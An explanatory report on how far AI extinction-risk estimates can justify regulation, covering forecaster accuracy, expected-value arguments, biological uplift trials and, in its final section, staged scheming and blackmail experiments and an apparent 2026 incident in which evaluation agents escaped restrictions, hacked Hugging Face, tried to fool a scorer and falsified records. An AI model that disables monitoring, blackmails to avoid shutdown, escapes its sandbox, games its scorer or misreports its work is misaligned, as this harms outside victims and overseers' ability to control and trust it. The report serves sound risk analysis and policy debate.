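Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance that things go very badly with AI at about one in four. That phrase covers more than extinction, so the figure is not his estimate of the probability of extinction alone.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is over 300 times the superforecasters' median for the longer period to 2050, although they made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

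Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in the International Business Times, also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The two remarks are compatible if he meant only that he could not rule the figure out. A legislature would need a stronger claim, because someone who cannot estimate a probability may also be unable to rule out a figure a thousand times smaller.

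### The forecasters' record on AI

One way to choose between these groups' estimates is to check their other predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute can now compare forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened, and four of those questions concerned AI test results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

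| AI result | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

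All four questions depend on how fast language models improve, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the questions are independent. Across all the subjects that FRI could check, including climate technology and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The average individual did no better than a simple rule assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

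An earlier contest run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, and that superforecasters did so again in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Under either account, past forecasts give little support to doubts that AI will soon be very capable.

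Faster AI progress does not by itself show that the high extinction estimates are right. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups assumed the same technology. They disagreed about whether such systems would try to kill everyone and whether they would be able to, which test scores cannot settle.

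FRI also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views of long-range risk. Participants with high reciprocal scores did give lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for experts. But only five experts were in the high-scoring group, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters may simply know one another's opinions well.

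### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and should not act on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If the government's reason is a probability, they argue, the forecaster must be able to explain where it came from. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic that such a probability is sound, and argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

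Induction estimates a probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as an insurer's accident records. For AI, forecasters have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases indicates how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves some judgement, but think that estimates of extinction risk from AI depend almost entirely on that judgement.

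Deduction works from a theory of how the outcome would come about. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid destroying civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, whose dangers depend on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a method that other people can check, which is premise 2. The asteroid example shows that they do not insist on observed harm of the size they want to prevent.

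The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, and forecasters who cannot explain a judgement may still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and then by less than one percentage point. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, telling the forecasters apart would take about a hundred million predictions under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

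They add that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a high number. The scoring argument seems weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and a forecaster who cares only about reputation can call extinction impossible without risking being shown wrong.

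They still want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase existential risk. They don't object to forecasts of nearer events, such as economic effects, where a forecaster's record of success would be informative.

### Replies

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that their principle of legitimacy would invalidate much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He relies on a survey in which he says a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, so "about half" would have been more accurate. The risk again included outcomes other than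 extinction.

Tokson also thinks that forecasters can estimate the parts of the problem separately and multiply the probabilities. They can use past breakthroughs to judge whether researchers will build very capable AI, existing systems that pursue the wrong goals to judge whether it will be safe, and the species that humans have wiped out to judge what might follow. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has made an estimate of this kind. He gave a 65 per cent chance that AI systems that can plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070, an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to use them, a 40 per cent chance that safe ones would be much harder to build, and a 65 per cent chance that some would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The product is about 14 per cent.

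Dividing the problem into parts helps a critic see where the number comes from, which partly meets the demand for an explanation, but not every part can be checked. Engineers can examine whether safe systems are harder to build, and the answer may change as techniques improve. The history of invasive species is much weaker evidence because rats and snakes, unlike AI systems, did not need factories, electricity and human customers to spread.

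When probabilities are unavailable, Tokson recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule known as maximin. He limits it to technologies with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Without that limit, a government would have to prepare for every imaginable disaster, but applying the limit requires at least a rough probability, which is itself in dispute. Maximin also doesn't help when every policy has the same worst case. For example, if one country halts development, another could build the dangerous system anyway, so the worst outcome of halting is still extinction.

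Defenders of forecasting argue, more modestly, that people who refuse to give probabilities still use words such as "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. With numbers, people can see how far they disagree and revise their estimates as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and reached 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still predicting that it would not happen. Forecasters can also say in advance which events would change their minds. These are good reasons to collect forecasts and follow them over time, but they support using forecasts to direct attention or research money more than to justify penalties.

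The hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor comes from a reader's comment beneath their essay, which argues that if the evidence is too poor to support a high estimate, it is also too poor to support their confidence that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related objection in a footnote explaining why they examine only reasons for overestimating the risk. They write that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers, and people who oppose restriction do not. This principle, which is premise 1, can justify leaving developers alone when nobody knows the probability, but it is not evidence that leaving them alone is safe.

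### The break-even sum

Some people think that precise estimates are unnecessary, because extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. If a measure costs C and would help to avoid a loss L, it is worth its cost in expectation when it reduces the probability of the loss by more than

C / L

Suppose L counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, at $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use to value preventing a death. L is then $83 quadrillion, and a measure costing $1 trillion breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by 1/83,000, or about 0.0012 percentage points. The next table compares that reduction with some published estimates.

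| Estimate of extinction from AI | Total risk | Share of the risk that a $1 trillion measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | Impossible: 12 times the whole risk |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.3% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |

Even on the 2100 estimate from the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, the $1 trillion measure would be justified if it removed one part in 300 of the risk. If each life were valued at only $1 million, it would have to remove about 3 per cent. A long halt could cost far more than $1 trillion, but at the original value of a life, a $50 trillion halt would still break even by removing about a sixth of the risk. If the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 in the first row is right, however, no measure costing $1 trillion could pay for itself through the extinction risk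 it removes before then.

The calculation is less conclusive than it appears, because nobody has estimated how much any particular measure would reduce the risk. The published figures cover both futures with strict laws and futures with none. One commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to restrain AI. If so, their low estimates are not an argument against restraint. The calculation requires two probabilities of extinction, one with the measure and one without it, but surveys have mostly asked for a single number without specifying either condition.

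A law may also fail, or only postpone the danger. Suppose a law has a 1 per cent chance of working and, if it works, removes the entire 0.38 per cent risk that the superforecasters estimated. The expected reduction is 0.0038 percentage points, about three times the reduction required to justify a law costing $1 trillion. Legislators should be suspicious of a test that a law can pass easily even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

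The same law might increase other risks, for instance by moving development to a less careful country or by delaying a defence against engineered viruses. An increase of 0.0038 percentage points in those risks would cancel the benefit, and no one can measure a change that small. Supporters and opponents can therefore each reach the answer they want by assuming an effect too small for the other side to disprove.

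### Pascal's mugging and minimum probabilities

Philosophers know an extreme version of this problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a short story. In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Anyone who always maximises expected value would have to hand over the wallet to this mugger and to any other who made a similar offer.

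Someone who accepts a probability of 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent is not in Pascal's position, since people buy insurance against less likely events. The comparison with Pascal fits if the true probability is something like one in a billion, or if the measure under discussion would change it by only that much. Even then, if L counts only people now alive, a reduction of one in a billion would justify spending at most $83 million. But like Feinberg's rule, the calculation sets no limit on what can be justified if the harm has no limit. If L also included ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, at equal value, that reduction would justify spending $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy.

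One remedy is for governments to ignore any danger, however large, whose probability is below a set minimum. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century that people may treat a chance of less than one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that this was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. A minimum would stop the mugger, who relies on increasing the reward without limit.

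A minimum is hard to apply because any danger falls below it if divided finely enough. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about one in 20,000 a year, which Buffon would have ignored. A single company's share of the risk would be smaller still. A workable rule would have to add up the risk from all developers over the whole period of exposure. Even that rule would treat a danger just above the minimum completely differently from one just below it, although no forecaster can tell them apart.

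Suppose a legislature set the minimum probability of extinction by 2100 at one in a thousand, the figure Justice Stevens used as his example of a significant risk in the benzene case. The medians of both groups in the tournament would exceed it, but the median of the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, 0.088 per cent, would fall just short. The decision would then depend on whether people who are good at predicting other forecasters' opinions are also good at judging the risk of extinction, which nobody has shown.

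Requiring a minimum probability still helps guard against invented catastrophes, but it cannot replace evidence about where the probability came from. For severe measures, it seems reasonable to require both a risk above some minimum and an account of how the harm would happen, with early steps that other people can check. The extinction estimates may meet the first requirement, but none meets the second on its own, because a median of opinions does not describe how the harm would happen. Tests of particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can at least examine the first steps.

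## Biological-risk tests and a trial with real novices

Researchers can check part of the path from an AI model to a biological weapon, although nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction. Developers test whether their models know enough to help someone make such a weapon. In 2025 a separate group of researchers gave similar models to people with almost no laboratory experience and measured what those people managed to do. Comparing the developers' tests with this trial bears directly on premise 3, that extrapolated estimates are not evidence that others can check.

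### How developers test for biological risk

The cheapest tests are sets of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and score how useful that help is. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. These studies are often very small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report published with a new model in June, describes one that compared seven chemists who had the model with three who didn't.

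Once models outscored experts, developers could no longer use the scores to rule the danger out. OpenAI responded in July 2025 by applying, as a precaution, its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It did the same for GPT-5 in August, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

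Anthropic had already taken this step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safeguards include programs called classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and stronger security against theft of the model. Both companies acted on extrapolated estimates, without a known case of harm. But they were restricting their own products, whereas a government that required the same safeguards by law would have to justify imposing them on others.

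### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct check on these estimates, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the developers' safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

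The participants then worked alone in a physical laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the laboratory work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure of success.

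| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| "Typical" task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the difference just missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended regularly. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without.

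The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing specific materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What nine successes can and cannot exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is fragile. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and at those rates 150 participants would have been enough. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, because it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting one. It had a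 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 per cent.

A very large effect is much harder to reconcile with the data. The top of the interval for the main measure, 2.62, would mean a success rate of about 17 per cent with models, less than half of what the researchers had planned for. The estimate for a typical task was calculated differently and has the same upper limit by coincidence. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave an 85.5 per cent probability that the language models helped at least a little. They had not planned this analysis beforehand, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for the others. It is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit.

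Five novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone, which may worry some readers more than the comparison does. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. The novices did not have to find and equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so the trial does not show that any of the nine could have made a weapon.

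### Whether the tests overstate the danger

To a sceptic, the trial shows extrapolation from AI tests failing its first serious check. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people, including superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, to predict the outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, but forecasters in this study overestimated how much high-scoring models would help someone with laboratory work.

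In another experiment, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Some novices used models of about the same generation, and the others worked without them. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts working without models on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that some of the benefit was lost before any laboratory work began.

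Researchers call this a problem of external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds in settings other than the one tested. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University brief for policymakers, suggest asking what exactly someone claims, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. The brief concentrates on claims about ability, but its authors say that the method also suits claims about risk. Applied to biology, it gives roughly this:

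| Claim | What researchers tested | How well the test supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models can outdo experts on laboratory questions | Models and virologists answered the same questions | Well, for questions of that kind |
| Models help novices answer such questions | Novices worked on a computer with and without models | Well |
| Models help novices do the laboratory work | Novices worked in a laboratory with and without models | Weakly: probably a modest benefit in mid-2025 |
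| Models make a biological attack more likely | Nothing directly | Only through forecasts |

An official who treated the first row as evidence for the last would skip two steps, and in this case the second turned out to be much weaker than most forecasters expected. OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, says that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

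The trial's external validity is also limited, because the models it used are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with choices that a person could make entirely at a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people with models who got that far used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original analysis. That analysis had found that 56 of the 60 requested the right materials, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

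Many of the failures therefore began with a wrong choice, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but it again extrapolates from models' written answers to laboratory work. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and published the results.

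Trials are slow compared with AI development. According to a METR essay by one of the trial's authors, the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four frontier models while it was running. A government that had to wait for such a trial before acting would always be judging an earlier generation of models. The essay proposes running a trial about every six months, with cheaper tests in between, and having companies build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The proposal covers only releases that a company can largely reverse, which excludes models published for anyone to download, because the developer cannot take them back when the results come in.

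The forecasters treated the trial as informative but not decisive. Before seeing the result, they gave a median probability of 0.3 per cent to a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. They also said that a future trial in which models raised success from 5 to 25 per cent would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent. Unlike most extinction estimates, these respond to evidence that other people can check. But the trial does not show how the forecasters arrived at the original 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of their first answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

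### Anthropic's two thresholds

A null result for novices is not very reassuring if the people most likely to succeed are already experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to separate these concerns. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

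The June 2026 card covers a model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, is for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with the CB-2 judgement, because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace them.

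Anthropic's strongest evidence on CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with an expert in the field, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random, and could occasionally do so even if the experts kept a real advantage. The teams also produced plans on paper, the kind of work where the trial with novices suggests that AI help looks most impressive.

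The trial by Hong and colleagues included no well-resourced actors, so it cannot refute Anthropic's statement about them. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the statement either, because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, nobody else can replicate Anthropic's uplift studies with experts. Under premise 2, a regulator would need to commission its own studies before relying on the statement to justify a severe measure. A seller's admission that its product is dangerous deserves some weight, although it also advertises the product's power.

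The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that month that, read literally, this described the help many models already gave with new weapons, but said that such a reading missed the risk it had in mind. By June the threshold required a model to substitute for the experts. The new wording may well be better, but the company rewrote the threshold when its own models had arguably crossed the old one. If such a threshold is to trigger a legal duty, the developer should not be able to amend it.

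### Why there is no numerical limit

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a common minimum threshold, a number based on expected harm that outsiders could audit at every company. They were able to propose one for computer attacks because there are records of past incidents and tests in which a model attempts an attack from start to finish. They concluded that the evidence for biology is too thin. Sophisticated biological attacks have hardly any modern record, so experts have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of victims, with no data to correct them. They also found no biological test that covers the whole path to an attack, is accepted across companies and is still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

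The available figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that in its studies with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

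Large gains on test questions need not mean a large increase in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 per cent chance of then carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 0.5 per cent. A model that made every plan perfect would raise that only to 1 per cent, because nearly all novices would still fail at the practical work. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on these practical obstacles for long, because some stages can be done in several ways and laboratory automation may turn the obstacles into problems that an AI model can solve.

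A legislature that wanted a numerical limit on biological risk today would have to invent the number. It could instead require developers to pay for independent trials, including trials with experts, which METR expects to be considerably harder to run. At around $2 million per trial, this requirement would be mildly coercive for companies of this size, and the government could impose it without first deciding how dangerous the models are.

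## Misbehaviour in tests and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Biological tests measure what a model can do, while other evaluations examine what it tends to do, particularly whether it deceives people or takes unauthorised actions. In 2024 and 2025, the best-known examples of such behaviour came from scenarios that researchers had staged, so a sceptic could dismiss them as products of the staging. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs) broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was testing them. Comparing the staged tests with this real event is a better check on premise 3 than further argument about the tests.

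### Two staged experiments

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues) in December 2024. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers or users do not share. The researchers gave six models a goal, usually with an instruction to achieve it at all costs. They then let each model find documents showing, for example, that its developers wanted something else or planned to replace it. Five of the six models acted covertly in at least one scenario. In one test, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in about 5 per cent of runs. After acting covertly, o1 kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions.

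Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company, and the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

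These rates apply to a scenario that researchers built to invite blackmail, in which the model faced a threat and had a ready means of countering it but few other options. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which the model wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference could mean that the tests understate the danger, but the researchers did not control which runs contained which remark, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

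### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised this kind of work and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Most of its authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the ape studies, researchers reported that chimpanzees were combining signs into something like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to cues from his trainers.

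According to Summerfield and colleagues, the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human intentions into what they saw, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in much of the research on scheming. Too many studies lack a control condition, which would show how often the behaviour occurs without the supposed cause, and too many describe models in terms that assume a human mind. They do not claim that the risk is imaginary, but they ask for explicit hypotheses, proper controls and more careful language.

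Apollo's instruction to pursue a goal at all costs shows why controls matter. A model that disables its monitoring after such an instruction may be following orders too literally rather than pursuing aims of its own. Apollo also ran some tests without the instruction and saw covert behaviour only rarely. Other laboratories can rerun both kinds of test, so the results meet premise 2. But in 2025 nobody could check whether models would behave similarly outside a scenario written to produce such behaviour.

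### The attack

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 difficult tasks called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this order of events:

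| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services |
| 8 July | After repairs, agents set up a new message board during the evaluation |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
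| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified attacker has broken in |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring picks up unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to many of the others.

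OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face, far below the 96 per cent in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. But a low rate did not provide protection, because one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. More than half of the agents that used the message board took part in the attack.

Some agents refused, writing that the attack was unethical, and left. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent wrote that it should not harm a real company and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO". As in Anthropic's experiment, the agents stated the relevant rule in their reasoning but often broke it anyway.

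### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because the test was faulty. Within hours, these agents had found ways to get the expected answers by cheating. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

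OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, since the investigators also found agents looking for solutions, though less often. Neither account suggests that the agents meant to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A company can remove broken tasks from a test, so part of the cause was fairly easy to correct. But people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, usually without knowing it.

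The evidence about deception is mixed. Agents put considerable effort into falsifying the records of what they had done, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined contained false entries. All of these were small trials that a reader could easily spot. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Deceiving the scorer is still a concern, because developers rely on automatic scorers to supervise far more work than people could read.

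### The damage, and other incidents

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, a legal commentary. Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt.

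A wave of similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count does not indicate how serious the other 79 were. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training again got past the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, this time without reported damage to outsiders.

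### How far the attack confirms the tests

In the staged experiments, models had taken unauthorised actions to pursue a goal, sometimes after writing that the action was wrong. The agents in July did the same on a real company's servers. This counts against dismissing the experiments as unrealistic, and against premise 3 if that premise means such tests are no evidence at all.

The July attack only partly matches the blackmail scenario, in which a model threatened a person because it faced replacement. The main motive in July was to pass a test. Researchers had a simpler explanation for that, called reward hacking, long before anyone staged a blackmail scenario. Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an unintended way to earn the reward that its developers use to train or score it. About a decade ago, for example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets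 repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI says that complex cheating increased during one of the training runs behind its internal model, and that the training rewarded it. Someone who expected reward hacking to grow with ability could have predicted much of the July attack without the staged experiments.

Invented numbers can show how much the attack might reasonably change a person's mind. Suppose that in 2025 she saw a 30 per cent chance that staged misbehaviour indicates how agents act on real systems. She put the chance of an attack like this by the end of 2026 at 50 per cent if so and 20 per cent if not. After the attack, her confidence should rise from 30 to about 52 per cent, which is a large change but leaves her close to undecided.

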